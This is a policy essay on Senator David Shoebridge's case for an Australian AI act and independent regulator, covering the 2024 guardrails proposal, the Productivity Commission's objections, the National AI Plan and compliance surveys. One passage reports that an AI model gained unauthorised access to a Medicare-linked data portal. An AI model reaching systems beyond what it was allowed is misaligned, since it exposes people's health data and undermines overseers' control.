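# David Shoebridge's case for an Australian AI act

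## The 2024 choice between voluntary guidance and binding rules

David Shoebridge is an Australian Greens senator for New South Wales. The Parliament of Australia lists him as deputy chair of the Senate committee that inquired into the adoption of AI in 2024, and in September 2026 the Australian Greens (2026) named him their spokesperson on digital rights and AI. He argues that Australia needs a dedicated AI act and an independent regulator to enforce it. The Labor government has relied on voluntary guidance and existing laws.

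An AI act was once one of the government's own options. On 5 September 2024 Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, released two documents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) took effect immediately but was not binding. Its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation document usually called the proposals paper, proposed ten mandatory duties for AI in high-risk settings, which the government called guardrails, and three ways of writing them into law. Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, presented the voluntary standard as preparation for the mandatory rules and gave the public until 4 October to comment on the paper.

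The department argued for binding rules in its consultation paper. It said its consultations had shown that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and cited the government's January 2024 conclusion that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm. Privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI, as did rules for sectors such as medical devices and finance. But the department thought many of these laws put duties on the businesses that use AI and not on the companies that build it, and tended to apply after harm had happened. It added that people who are harmed may struggle to prove it because the system's workings are obscure. The department relied largely on submissions to identify these gaps and described them in general terms, without examining an Australian case in which one of them had defeated a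 claim.

### The ten guardrails

Both lists apply to developers, the organisations that design, build or train AI, and to deployers, which use or supply an AI system to provide a product or service. In plain words, the guardrails tell an organisation to:

1. decide who answers for its use of AI, train its staff, and publish how it will comply with the rules;
2. identify the risks of a system and reduce them, for as long as the system is in use;
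3. secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can understand the system, oversee it and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has produced what they see or hear;
7. give the people affected a way to challenge the outcome;
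8. share what it knows about data, models and risks with the other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check its compliance;
10. in the voluntary list, consult the people whom the system affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness; in the mandatory list, complete a conformity assessment, which means demonstrating and certifying that it has complied with the guardrails.

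The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Australia* (2024), described the first nine guardrails as identical in form. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had matched them on purpose, so that a business following the voluntary standard would already follow most of the practices a later law would require. The standard uses the language of a law, stating that organisations "must" have appropriate data governance and keep records, but the department noted in it that it creates no new legal obligations.

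The two lists differ on the tenth guardrail. The mandatory version would require a company to complete a conformity assessment before it put a high-risk system on the market. The company would have to repeat the assessment periodically, and also whenever it retrained the system or changed it in a way that significantly affected compliance. It would then hold a certificate that it could show to the public. The voluntary list has no equivalent, and the department suggested only that organisations prepare by improving their records, transparency and testing. The mandatory version kept some consultation in its second guardrail, which would require organisations to consider effects on people and communities before using a system. The department wanted people from the affected communities to be involved in that assessment.

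The department conceded that record keeping could be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms. It asked how to reduce this burden and mentioned that those firms could be allowed to keep less detailed documents, as in the European Union.

### Which AI the binding rules would reach

The voluntary standard covers every organisation that develops or deploys AI. The mandatory guardrails would have covered fewer, and the department drew the boundary mainly by looking at what a system is for. Five of its principles name kinds of harm that a use might foreseeably do:

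- to a person's human rights;
- to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- to a person's legal position, reputation or something of similar weight;
- to groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The sixth concerns how severe and widespread the harm would be. An organisation would consider how many people the system could hurt, how likely that was, whether some groups would suffer more than others, and how well its own precautions worked.

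The European Union and Canada had instead used lists of high-risk uses in fields such as employment and law enforcement. The department worried that a list would include harmless tools, though it asked respondents whether they would prefer one. Principles adapt more easily to new technology but give less certainty. Organisations would first judge for themselves whether a use was high-risk, and a company with a borderline system would have an obvious incentive to decide that it was not. The department's examples reduce this uncertainty somewhat. Automated rostering could be high-risk if, for instance, the software did not account for an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk, and neither would unlocking a phone with one's face.

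General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fit this test badly because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with them. The department therefore defined them by their capability, as models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and proposed applying the guardrails to all of them. The paper is not quite consistent about which models this covers. An earlier passage limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and the department also asked in its consultation questions whether to set the threshold by computing power, with 10^25 or 10^26 as examples, or by the advice of a scientific panel. A less capable general-purpose model would meet the broad definition but fall outside these narrower limits.

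Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to do adversarial testing, deliberately trying to bring out dangerous capabilities. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would have had to disclose the training to the government. The department wanted Australia's rules to stay close to those of other countries because companies abroad build most of the highly capable models.

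### Three ways to write the rules into law

The guardrails could have become binding without an AI act. The department offered three legal routes and asked the public which would work best.

One option was to amend existing laws individually. Each government agency would review the laws it administers and add any missing guardrails. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, a company working in a single sector would be less likely to face duplicate duties, and the government could learn as it went. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected this approach to worsen existing gaps and inconsistencies. Agencies might define AI differently, and regulators short of money or technical skill might delay the work. Duties that apply before a product reaches the market could be added only to regimes that already allow for them, such as the one for medicines and medical devices.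 The department also thought this approach might take longer to cover the economy and that companies working across several sectors would face a heavier compliance burden.

Under the second option, parliament would pass a single framework law containing the definitions, the threshold for high-risk AI and the guardrails. To "activate" its provisions, parliament or the agencies would have to amend other laws to refer to them. Each existing regulator would then enforce them with the penalties it already had. This would give everyone the same definitions and leave companies less room to exploit differences between laws. But it would not widen the scope of existing laws, so if one did not cover the developer of a model, the guardrails attached to it might not either. The agencies would also need time to agree on their amendments and coordinate when to make them.

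The third option, a standalone AI act, would impose the duties directly on developers as well as deployers, across the whole economy. The department said this would provide the fullest coverage and the most consistent enforcement, and make it easier to align with Europe and Canada. An act could also create an independent AI regulator, whose expertise other regulators could draw on. The department named three drawbacks: duplicated obligations, harder coordination between regulators, and the resources and time needed to find or establish a regulator. To address duplication, it pointed to Canada's draft law, which excluded AI in medical devices because other legislation already regulated them. An Australian act could likewise not apply wherever a sector's own law met or exceeded its standard.

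The department did not recommend any of the three options, but its comparison leans towards the act. It noted that good drafting could reduce the first two drawbacks of an act, whereas it predicted that sector-by-sector amendment would probably end in "regulatory siloes". The department did not estimate the cost of any option, so a reader could not tell how much a new regulator would cost or whether the added consistency would be worth the money.

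The regulator in the third option could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Shoebridge asks for both an act and an independent regulator, but under the department's scheme a government could pass an act without creating a new agency to serve as the regulator.

### A company that screens job applicants

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources used software that screens job applicants as an example of risky AI in both the voluntary standard and the proposals paper. In the standard, it contrasted software that prioritises applicants for interview, which could deny a suitable person a job or discriminate against a whole group, with a low-risk tool that suggests when to reorder stock. In the proposals paper, it classed an automated CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job as high-risk, and cited Amazon, which had scrapped a hiring program that favoured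 men.

Under the voluntary standard, the chain can ignore all ten guardrails. It need not test the software for bias, tell applicants that software ranked them, or give them anyone to complain to, and no authority can penalise it just for failing to follow the standard. If it chooses to follow the guardrails, it can use the standard's procurement guidance to write them into its contract with the vendor.

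The chain must still follow the general law. Anti-discrimination law applies if the software shuts people out because of their sex, race, age or disability. Privacy law can require the chain to keep personal information accurate, and its directors have to understand the risks of the systems they approve. But an applicant the software unfairly rejects must first suspect that software was involved, then learn enough about it to make a case.

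Mandatory guardrails would have divided the work between the chain and its vendor. As the developer, the vendor would check its training data, record where the data came from, and test how well the software performs. Testing a hiring tool would presumably mean comparing results across groups of applicants, as the department expected for facial recognition. The vendor would also design the tool for human oversight, explain its limits to the chain, and complete the conformity assessment before the chain used it.

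The chain, as deployer, would publish its accountability arrangements and assess the risks of using the tool in its hiring. It would train the staff who oversee the rankings and tell applicants that it uses AI in the decision. Applicants could complain to the chain, and someone there would be responsible for stepping in. The chain would also watch for new risks and report serious failures to the vendor. If it retrained the software on records of its past hires, it might need a new conformity assessment. It might also become a developer, because the department had not settled how far a deployer could adapt a model before taking on a developer's duties.

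Both companies would have to prove their compliance by keeping records for the authorities and obtaining the certificate. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would carry out the assessment. A vendor that certifies its own product offers applicants less assurance than an independent assessor could, although a regulator could still demand the records behind the certificate.

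The choice between amending existing laws and passing a standalone act would also affect the applicant. If the government amended existing laws one by one, the vendor might have no duties before sale unless an existing law already allowed for them. A standalone act would cover the vendor from the start.

These duties never applied to the chain, because the government abandoned the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The government had already published a successor to the voluntary standard that October, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and added advice for developers. The law firm Allens treated the guidance as a replacement for the standard in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), and the Department of Industry, Science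 and Resources now lists the 2024 standard as no longer in use. The six practices are also voluntary, so the chain may ignore them.

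## Shoebridge's case for an AI act and an independent regulator

When the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025, it also did not follow the advice of the Senate inquiry in which Shoebridge had taken part. Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator, chaired that inquiry (*Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). In November 2024 the committee recommended "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI" (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). It expressly tied this recommendation to the third option in the proposals paper, the standalone act.

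The committee wanted to keep the department's principles for deciding which uses are high-risk, but add a list of examples that included general-purpose models. The list would have left less to companies' judgement. The committee also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work. It did not call for an AI regulator in any of its thirteen recommendations, but it supported a body to monitor automated decisions in government services.

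In *Dissenting report*, opposition Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds accused the government of doing nothing for ten months, but insisted that any framework leave room for the jobs and productivity AI might bring.

### From a national strategy to an AI act

Shoebridge attached additional comments to the report on behalf of the Australian Greens. He was disappointed that the committee had not proposed an overarching strategy to bring Australia into line with the United Kingdom, Europe and California. He also thought the committee had neglected mainstream uses of AI by concentrating on high-risk ones. He considered many of these mainstream uses positive but thought they all carried some risk.

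He then made four recommendations of his own. The government should:

- consult on a national AI strategy, covering local industry, the workforce and the environment;
- issue guidance to stop companies using old contracts with performers and writers to claim their voices, likenesses or work for AI;
- allow automated decisions without human intervention only where they leave the people concerned better off;
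- plan for the energy, water and materials that data centres consume.

He did not ask for an AI act by name. The committee had already recommended one, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean he opposed it. But it meant the government could answer him without discussing regulation. In its April 2026 response to the inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) addressed his four points under data centres, AI adoption, workers, copyright and automated decisions, but none under AI safety and regulation.

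In October 2024, a month before the final report, the committee published an interim report on AI and elections. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge proposed something much more specific, a temporary ban on political deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). The ban would run from the formal start of the next federal election until the day after the vote and would lapse when the new parliament began. It would cover unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates, with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings. He pointed out that anyone could lawfully publish a fake video of the prime minister if it carried the authorisation that electoral law requires. By "unauthorised" he presumably meant videos that the candidate had not approved, since otherwise the ban would not have covered his own example.

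The 2025 election went ahead without his ban. According to the Australian Government, its election integrity taskforce concluded afterwards that AI had not interfered with the delivery of the election and had probably not affected trust in the results. That is some evidence against his warning, though it does not settle whether fake videos misled any voters about a candidate.

### The regulator and its price

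In their platform for that election, *Digital Rights*, the Australian Greens promised an independent regulator that would require "Digital Rights Impact Assessments" for AI that can negatively affect the public. A separate Digital Rights Commissioner would work alongside the regulator. The Greens also proposed an AI Workplace Change Division within the industrial relations body, which they call Fair Work Australia. The division could review and amend an employer's plans to introduce AI that would have a large effect on staff, which is a much stronger power than checking whether the employer had assessed the risks.

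The Parliamentary Budget Office, which costs parties' election promises, estimated in *Independent Regulator of Digital Rights* (2025) that the regulator would cost A$115.1 million up to the middle of 2029. Spending would start at A$25.1 million in 2026–27 and reach A$50 million a year by 2028–29. The model was eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which has 140 staff and a budget of that size. In *Digital Rights Commissioner* (2025), the office estimated that the commissioner would cost another A$4.9 million over the same period. The workplace division would add to these costs.

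The AI Safety Institute, which advises the government but does not regulate anyone, will receive A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The Greens' regulator would cost about six times as much, which is still a small budget for an agency meant to supervise AI across the whole economy.

The budget office did not assess whether A$50 million a year would be enough. It warned that the cost depends heavily on how fast organisations take up AI, which it had not estimated. It left out income from fines because it could not predict how many organisations would break the rules. The funding would not rise with inflation, so as staff costs climb from A$27.5 million to a projected A$30.1 million by 2035–36, less would be left for suppliers and equipment. The workload could be enormous. The Australian Government says that 40 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, and the Greens' platform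 would require an assessment wherever a system "can negatively impact the public". Unless the regulator could exempt minor uses, its 140 staff would struggle even to read the assessments.

The Greens did not mention an AI act in the platform. Shoebridge called for "a stand alone AI Act" on 6 August 2025 in the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), a response to a report by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. He also wanted the act to come with an AI Safety Commission to manage and regulate emerging risks. He did not say whether this commission was the digital rights regulator under a new name or a second body, so the budget office's figure may not apply to it.

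In a statement that the Australian Greens published in September 2026, Shoebridge asked for an AI act and a Minister for AI. The statement did not include his July call for a regulator. A minister sets policy and answers to the prime minister, while an independent regulator applies the law to particular companies, including ones that the government hopes will invest in Australia.

### The argument and its support

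Shoebridge's argument is spread across several short statements. He says the government responds slowly to AI because responsibility for it is scattered. He argues that large foreign companies will not restrain themselves, and that only a body with statutory powers can enforce protections against them. He also says an AI industry that people trust could give Australia a commercial advantage.

In September 2026, Shoebridge blamed an incoherent and slow response on responsibility spread across government and a jumble of legislation, but he did not name a decision that had stalled between departments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had made a better case for his position in 2024, when it warned about amending laws one by one. His best example of delay, the deepfake ban, supports a different conclusion, because he blamed the government's refusal to act and proposed a short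 change to electoral law. Scattered responsibility is also at least as good a reason to appoint a coordinating minister as to pass an AI act.

He gives more support to the claim that companies will not restrain themselves. The Australian Greens' undated petition *Protect Australians From AI* accuses the makers of ChatGPT, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion of training their models on millions of Australian works without permission or payment. The Senate committee made the same complaint, describing "unprecedented theft" by multinational technology companies. An incident in 2026 is a stronger example for safety. OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government ordered a review in September.

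The claim that enforcement needs statutory powers is easy to accept. In July 2026 Shoebridge added, in the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building* (2026), that a coordinating office would not protect anyone from harm. Neither point shows that Australia needs a new regulator. Its privacy, consumer and online safety regulators already have statutory powers, and the Greens modelled their proposed regulator on one of them. Shoebridge would have to show that these bodies lack the powers, expertise or money to deal with AI. In August 2025 he said only that leaving AI to them was "already failing Australians".

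The commercial argument is the most speculative. Shoebridge says only that safer and more ethical AI "could" set Australia apart in a market focused on short-term profit, and he offers no figures. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, provides a little evidence. In it, 44 per cent of organisations with AI standards or guidelines credited them with greater innovation and competitive advantage. These are the organisations' own impressions of standards they chose to adopt. If responsible AI is profitable, companies also have a reason to practise it without a law.

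### How far organisations follow voluntary guidance

Fifth Quadrant's surveys are more useful for testing whether voluntary guidance works. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources sponsored them through the National AI Centre, so they do not come from campaigners for regulation.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) surveyed people with influence over AI strategy at 413 organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. It gave each organisation two points for each of 38 responsible practices it reported having in place and one for each it planned, then converted the total to a score out of 100. The average score was 44.

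The best-known result is a gap between what organisations believed and what they did. Fifth Quadrant took eight statements, such as "Our AI systems are designed to be safe", and paired each with one practice. On average 78 per cent of respondents agreed with the statements, but only 29 per cent had adopted the practices. For example, 73 per cent agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge the use or outcomes of their AI, but only 30 per cent had set up a way to remedy harm that AI caused to members of the public.

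The 49-point gap probably overstates the self-deception, because some of the pairs are poorly matched. Fifth Quadrant compared the claim that a company's AI complies with privacy and security rules with whether the company had reported security vulnerabilities, but a company that had found none would have had nothing to report. The survey also ran in March and April 2024, five months before the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, so it doesn't measure how organisations responded to it.

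The 2025 edition provides limited evidence on this. Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 organisations in April and May 2025, about seven months after the release, and expanded its list to 45 practices to match the ten guardrails. About a third of respondents said they used the standard. The average score was 43, almost unchanged.

| Survey | Respondents | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 413, before the standard existed | 44 |
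| 2025 | 418, after its release | 43 |

The firm again compared confidence with practice, guardrail by guardrail, and found the widest gap in human oversight. While 58 per cent of respondents were highly confident that people could control their systems or intervene, 23 per cent had adopted specific oversight measures for AI that learns or acts autonomously. However, in the same survey, 37 per cent said they had a mechanism for people to intervene in AI decisions, which is much closer to what the confidence question asked. Using that figure narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to 21.

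Nearly 250 organisations later completed an online version of the assessment. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reported an average score of 44 and particularly few controls on systems already in use. Only 20 per cent had robust processes to detect when a live system drifted or caused unintended effects. The organisations rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, which the firm considered close to their measured performance. They had volunteered for the assessment and may have been more candid or better informed than the earlier respondents.

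These figures support Shoebridge's case in one respect, because most organisations had not adopted most of the recommended practices and the standard had made no visible difference in its first months. They do not show that a law would have done better, because the surveys had no comparison group under binding rules. They also do not directly test his claim about large foreign companies, since the respondents were mostly businesses and public bodies that use AI. But two results do favour placing duties on developers, as a standalone act could. In 2025, 67 per cent of the organisations used systems from outside vendors, and 21 per cent had checked a vendor's claims about its system's performance. A company that buys software to rank job applicants, for example, will often be relying on claims it has not checked.

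### Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom

In August 2025 Shoebridge also said that Australia was becoming AI's "wild west" while Europe, Canada and the UK were building "proper AI laws". Of the three, only Europe was building such laws.

When Shoebridge spoke, the European Union's AI Act had been in force for a year. Its bans on certain uses of AI already applied, and duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply four days earlier. The duties for high-risk systems, which most resemble the Australian guardrails, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the act to postpone them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Europe therefore has the kind of law he wants, but job applicants rejected by software there cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties, which would help them most.

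Shoebridge cited Canada as an example, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the bill on which the Australian proposals paper had drawn, had already lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. No replacement was before the Canadian parliament that August.

The UK had no general AI act either and was changing its general laws one at a time. In a debate that December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP called deepfake pornography a "glaring omission" from the Online Safety Act of 2023 and complained that parliament was only now dealing with it, in a bill on crime and policing. Australia had taken the same route in August 2024, when it amended its Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images made with AI. On this point the UK is closer to the approach Shoebridge criticises than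 to the one he recommends.

His comparison still shows that an AI act is possible, because the EU has one. The European delay also suggests that a government has more work to do after passing an act, and that the duties on high-risk uses may be the hardest to bring into effect.

### What the act would contain

These statements do not give enough detail to draft Shoebridge's act without guesswork. The petition, which is the fullest list of demands, calls for a "comprehensive" act that would stop dangerous AI before its release. It also calls for payment to artists, control over personal data, explanations of AI decisions, consultation with workers, and cuts to the emissions of data centres. The Greens list most of these alongside the act, without indicating which belong in it and which would need changes to copyright, privacy or employment law.

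The largest gap is the scope. In 2024 Shoebridge objected to a focus on high-risk AI, which suggests a law that also covers ordinary uses. In July 2026 he asked for "mandatory guardrails", which the government had meant for a narrower range of AI. The platform's test, whether AI can negatively affect the public, is the widest of the three. Software that ranks job applicants would clearly meet it. The payroll software that the department would probably have left out might also meet it, because a mistake could leave someone underpaid. The Greens do not say whether the vendor or the employer would write the impact assessment, or whether the regulator could keep a product off the market after reading it.

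Shoebridge does not propose penalties or a threshold at which stricter duties would begin. The budget office assumed that the regulator would collect fines, though the office had no amounts to work with. He also does not say whether developers of the most advanced models would face extra duties, such as outside testing before release, or the same duties as a company that builds rostering software. That distinction has become more important since November 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and safety standards for only the developers of the most advanced models, as Xinhua reported.

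The government has left some of the same details open. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) noted that Labor had yet to set out specific penalties and that much would depend on which companies count as "frontier" developers. The government can have a department work out these details when it drafts its bill. Shoebridge, as a minor-party senator, has fewer resources and less reason to settle every clause in advance, but without a scope or a threshold, nobody can estimate how many businesses his act would bind or compare its costs with its benefits.

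## The case for relying on existing laws, and the reply

The fullest official argument against an AI act is in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of an inquiry the treasurer requested. In August 2025, the commission had already advised the government to pause all work on the mandatory guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025).

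The commission observes that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People committed fraud, discriminated against job applicants and spread fake pictures before AI, which has made some of these things cheaper to do on a large scale. The commission therefore wants lawmakers to look at the harm that AI adds in a particular use. The agency responsible for each field would carry out a "gap analysis" to work out how people use AI there, who could prevent the harm, and whether existing law covers it or would do so with better enforcement. If there is a gap, the government should first try to amend the law or pass one that applies whatever the technology, and write rules specifically for AI only as a last resort.

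Hiring shows the appeal of relying on existing laws. A ban on discriminating against job applicants applies whether the employer uses software or a manager's hunch. A rule written only for AI would not cover the manager, and might discourage employers from using software that was fairer than the manager. But the commission accepts that general law is sometimes inadequate. For example, Australia requires imported vehicles to meet design rules because the government judged that it could not otherwise deal with dangerous defects.

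The commission considered the ten guardrails good voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. It said the government had ignored what existing laws, or new general ones, could do. It feared the rules for general-purpose models would cover everyday tools such as ChatGPT. It also complained that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk management, rather than outcomes, and would duplicate rules that makers of medical devices already follow.

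The complaint that the government ignored existing law is weak, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had offered to amend existing laws instead of passing an act, and suggested that an act need not apply where a sector's own rules were as strict. The complaint about processes is stronger, because a company can document its tests diligently and still sell a biased product. But the rules for vehicles and medical devices also rely on checking a product before anyone is hurt, and the commission does not object to those.

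Its economic argument is that even the threat of new rules can make companies put off investing. The Australian Information Industry Association told the commission that unfinished legislation had created a "wait-and-see" effect. The software company MYOB wanted to know what was happening with the guardrails, when they might arrive and who would be legally responsible under them. Both complaints are about indecision, which the government could have ended either by passing an act or by abandoning the plan for one.

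The commission also cited studies of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. One found that the law halved the entry of new apps into the global market, and another that European technology ventures attracted 24 per cent less investment relative to American ones. The commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term. The GDPR also binds almost any organisation that handles personal data, whereas the guardrails would have applied only to high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The evidence is a stronger objection to Shoebridge's proposals, which might cover any AI that can negatively affect the public.

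The commission also found no international model to follow. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, those with broad AI laws produced about 35 per cent of the group's output, while those with no AI law in force produced 49 per cent. The commission counted American states separately.

### The A$116 billion estimate

The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to Australia's GDP over the next decade. It adapted the economist Daron Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average productivity gain in that activity. Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and capital.

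The commission assumed that AI could help with 20 per cent of tasks and would be profitable to use for 70 per cent of those, or 14 per cent of activity. To work out the gain, it used Acemoglu's estimate that AI saves 21.5 per cent of the labour on a task, which he had lowered from the 27 per cent found in studies to allow for harder tasks. It assumed that half of all uses would save only labour and the other half would also save equipment and office space, which gave an average gain of 16.4 per cent. It multiplied 14 per cent by 16.4 per cent to get 2.3 per cent, then divided by labour's share of national income, 0.53, to get a 4.3 per cent rise in GDP. Since A$116 billion is about 4.3 per cent of one year's GDP, it is best understood as extra annual output by the end of the decade, not as a total over ten years.

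In an Australian Greens statement in August 2025, Shoebridge accused the commission of using "overly optimistic financial projections" to avoid proper rules. Most of the forecasts the commission reviewed were higher than its own, some as high as 13 per cent. But Acemoglu's was only 0.53 per cent, mainly because he expected AI to be profitable for only 23 per cent of the exposed tasks. Using his 23 per cent in the commission's calculation, with everything else unchanged, cuts its A$116 billion estimate to about A$38 billion. However, most of the studies behind the labour savings tested older AI models, so the gain on each task could be larger. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, but not obviously too high.

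Shoebridge could have made a better objection, which is that the A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI is worth, and the commission said it could not estimate the effects of AI reforms directly. An act would change the total mainly by changing how many firms use AI. If it reduced profitable uses by a tenth, the loss would be nearly A$12 billion a year by the commission's arithmetic. If it made customers and businesses trust AI more, it could raise the total. In a response published by its university, UTS (2025), the Human Technology Institute expected good regulation to help productivity in this way. Neither the institute nor the commission measured the effect of an AI act on adoption.

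Shoebridge also said the commission considered people's consent to AI training on their personal information "less important than corporate profits". The commission objected to relying on consent because asking for it often becomes a box-ticking exercise, and the Human Technology Institute agreed with it about the limits of consent. The commission was not indifferent to privacy, since its final report recommended a legal duty to handle personal information in a way that is fair and reasonable. But under that duty a company would be the first to judge what was fair, and Shoebridge wants people to be able to refuse.

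### From Husic to the National AI Plan

The government changed industry ministers before the commission gave its advice. Ed Husic, who released the proposals paper in 2024, had been a leading advocate of an enforceable AI act but met resistance, according to Rintoul in *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. He lost the industry portfolio and his place in cabinet in May 2025. Tim Ayres replaced him, and Henry Fraser, of the QUT School of Law, dates the guardrails' disappearance to that change. Husic's departure removed the act's main supporter from cabinet, though this does not prove that he lost his job over AI.

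On 2 December 2025 the Australian Government published its new policy, the *National AI Plan* (2025). Under the plan, the government would rely on Australia's "largely technology-neutral" laws and leave each regulator in charge of AI in its own field. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for instance, would continue to oversee medical software, and the eSafety Commissioner would deal with online abuse. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, advise ministers and regulators, and collect reports of gaps in the law. The government would then make targeted changes, and it promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

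This was close to what the Productivity Commission had recommended, except that the government had not finished looking for gaps in existing laws. The commission knew of completed reviews by the health department, the medicines regulator and the Treasury. But the government's review of copyright was still under way, and it promised in the plan to continue its analysis of workplace law. The government had therefore dropped the guardrails before finding out whether general law could serve the same purpose. The commission still welcomed the plan, but urged the government to complete the reviews and begin any that were missing.

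Business groups made a similar case. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council, said Australia's workplace, privacy, discrimination and safety laws already provided "world-leading safeguards" (Bawden, 2025, *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*). He wanted a full gap analysis of workplace protections before anyone proposed expanding them, and warned that new rules could discourage investment and slow adoption. It is odd to call the safeguards world-leading before doing the analysis that would test that claim.

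Tania Constable, chief executive of the Minerals Council, called for "light touch" regulation and said mining companies need freedom to test and refine technology that can make work safer. The council had warned in July against letting unions or any other outside body veto new technology. That is a serious objection to the workplace division in the Greens' platform, which could amend an employer's plans. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to test hiring software or keep records, because such a duty would not let anyone veto a mine's automation.

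In its April 2026 response to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government again called existing laws the foundation of its approach and stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". It grouped the committee's call for a dedicated act with other safety recommendations and did not explain why an act would be worse. It listed the reforms it was pursuing instead, including a duty on technology companies to prevent online harms.

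In June, Ayres told ABC News (2026) he was not persuaded that an act written in 2026 would meet "the challenges of 2027, let alone 2030". AI has changed so quickly that detailed technical rules would probably go out of date, but parliament can put general duties in an act and leave the details to standards that a regulator updates. The department had proposed principles instead of a fixed list of high-risk uses partly for this reason. Ayres's objection also applies to existing laws, which are older, and ministers were amending several of them. Within months of his comment, the government had announced plans for mandatory AI standards.

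### Shoebridge's answer to the plan

Shoebridge said Australians deserved real protections, not "glib assurances that pretend our existing laws are up to the ...", Bawden reported. In Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor’s National AI Plan mixed*, he accused Labor of abandoning the guardrails "under the guise of a delay" and choosing corporate profits over community rights. He argued the government was ignoring a mental health crisis driven by AI algorithms, and thought it absurd to allow unregulated AI agents while banning children from social media to protect their mental health. His most disturbing example was the plan to make more Australian data available to AI systems before fixing privacy and consent laws.

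The point about data is the strongest of these. The government said in the same plan that it was still working on a modern Privacy Act, so it was encouraging the use of data under a law it already wanted to replace. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner now at the Human Technology Institute, told ABC News that the privacy protections were far from robust. In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch welcomed the government's continued interest in privacy reform but regarded it as an aspiration rather than a commitment.

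Shoebridge's criticism of the AI Safety Institute is less convincing as an argument for a regulator. He called the institute a "toothless tiger" and compared it with the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in his view had also promised much and been ineffective. The institute has no enforcement powers, but the commission does have legal powers to investigate, so if it has disappointed him, a new statutory body may too.

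### Gaps in existing law

Neither the Productivity Commission nor the government claimed that existing law was complete. The commission described four kinds of gap and favoured a different remedy for each.

| Gap | Example | Remedy the commission favoured |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or spreads one that was rare | Sexual deepfakes | Amend general law, as parliament did in 2024 |
| A law may not cover something when AI does it | Uncertainty over who is the "manufacturer" of an AI product | Clarify the wording |
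| A law applies, but AI makes breaches much more common | Fraud | Enforce the law better or raise penalties |
| A law applies, but responsibility is hard to prove | A system that nobody can readily explain | Choose a remedy for each area after a gap analysis |

Legal scholars complain mainly about the difficulty of proof. The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decisions, told the commission that the complexity and opacity of AI systems and their supply chains make any existing law "extremely difficult" to apply. In March 2026, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fraser argued in the centre's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government had identified these problems years earlier and that they persisted.

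An applicant rejected by hiring software faces several obstacles to suing. Even if discrimination law supports her claim, the evidence is in the vendor's model and the employer's records. The employer may say it does not know how the ranking works, and the vendor may say the employer chose the settings. She would have to pay for lawyers, and probably an expert, to resolve this over a job she might not have got anyway. ARPS Media's *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI*, a republished article, makes the general argument that accountability should not depend on individuals successfully suing well-resourced companies.

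In other areas existing law works better. The Treasury found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones and identified only minor points to clarify. The Therapeutic Goods Administration found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although it wanted further work on several definitions. These are good reasons not to write new rules for every faulty chatbot or diagnostic tool. But they do little for the job applicant, because a consumer's right to a refund or repair is no use to someone who did not buy the hiring software.

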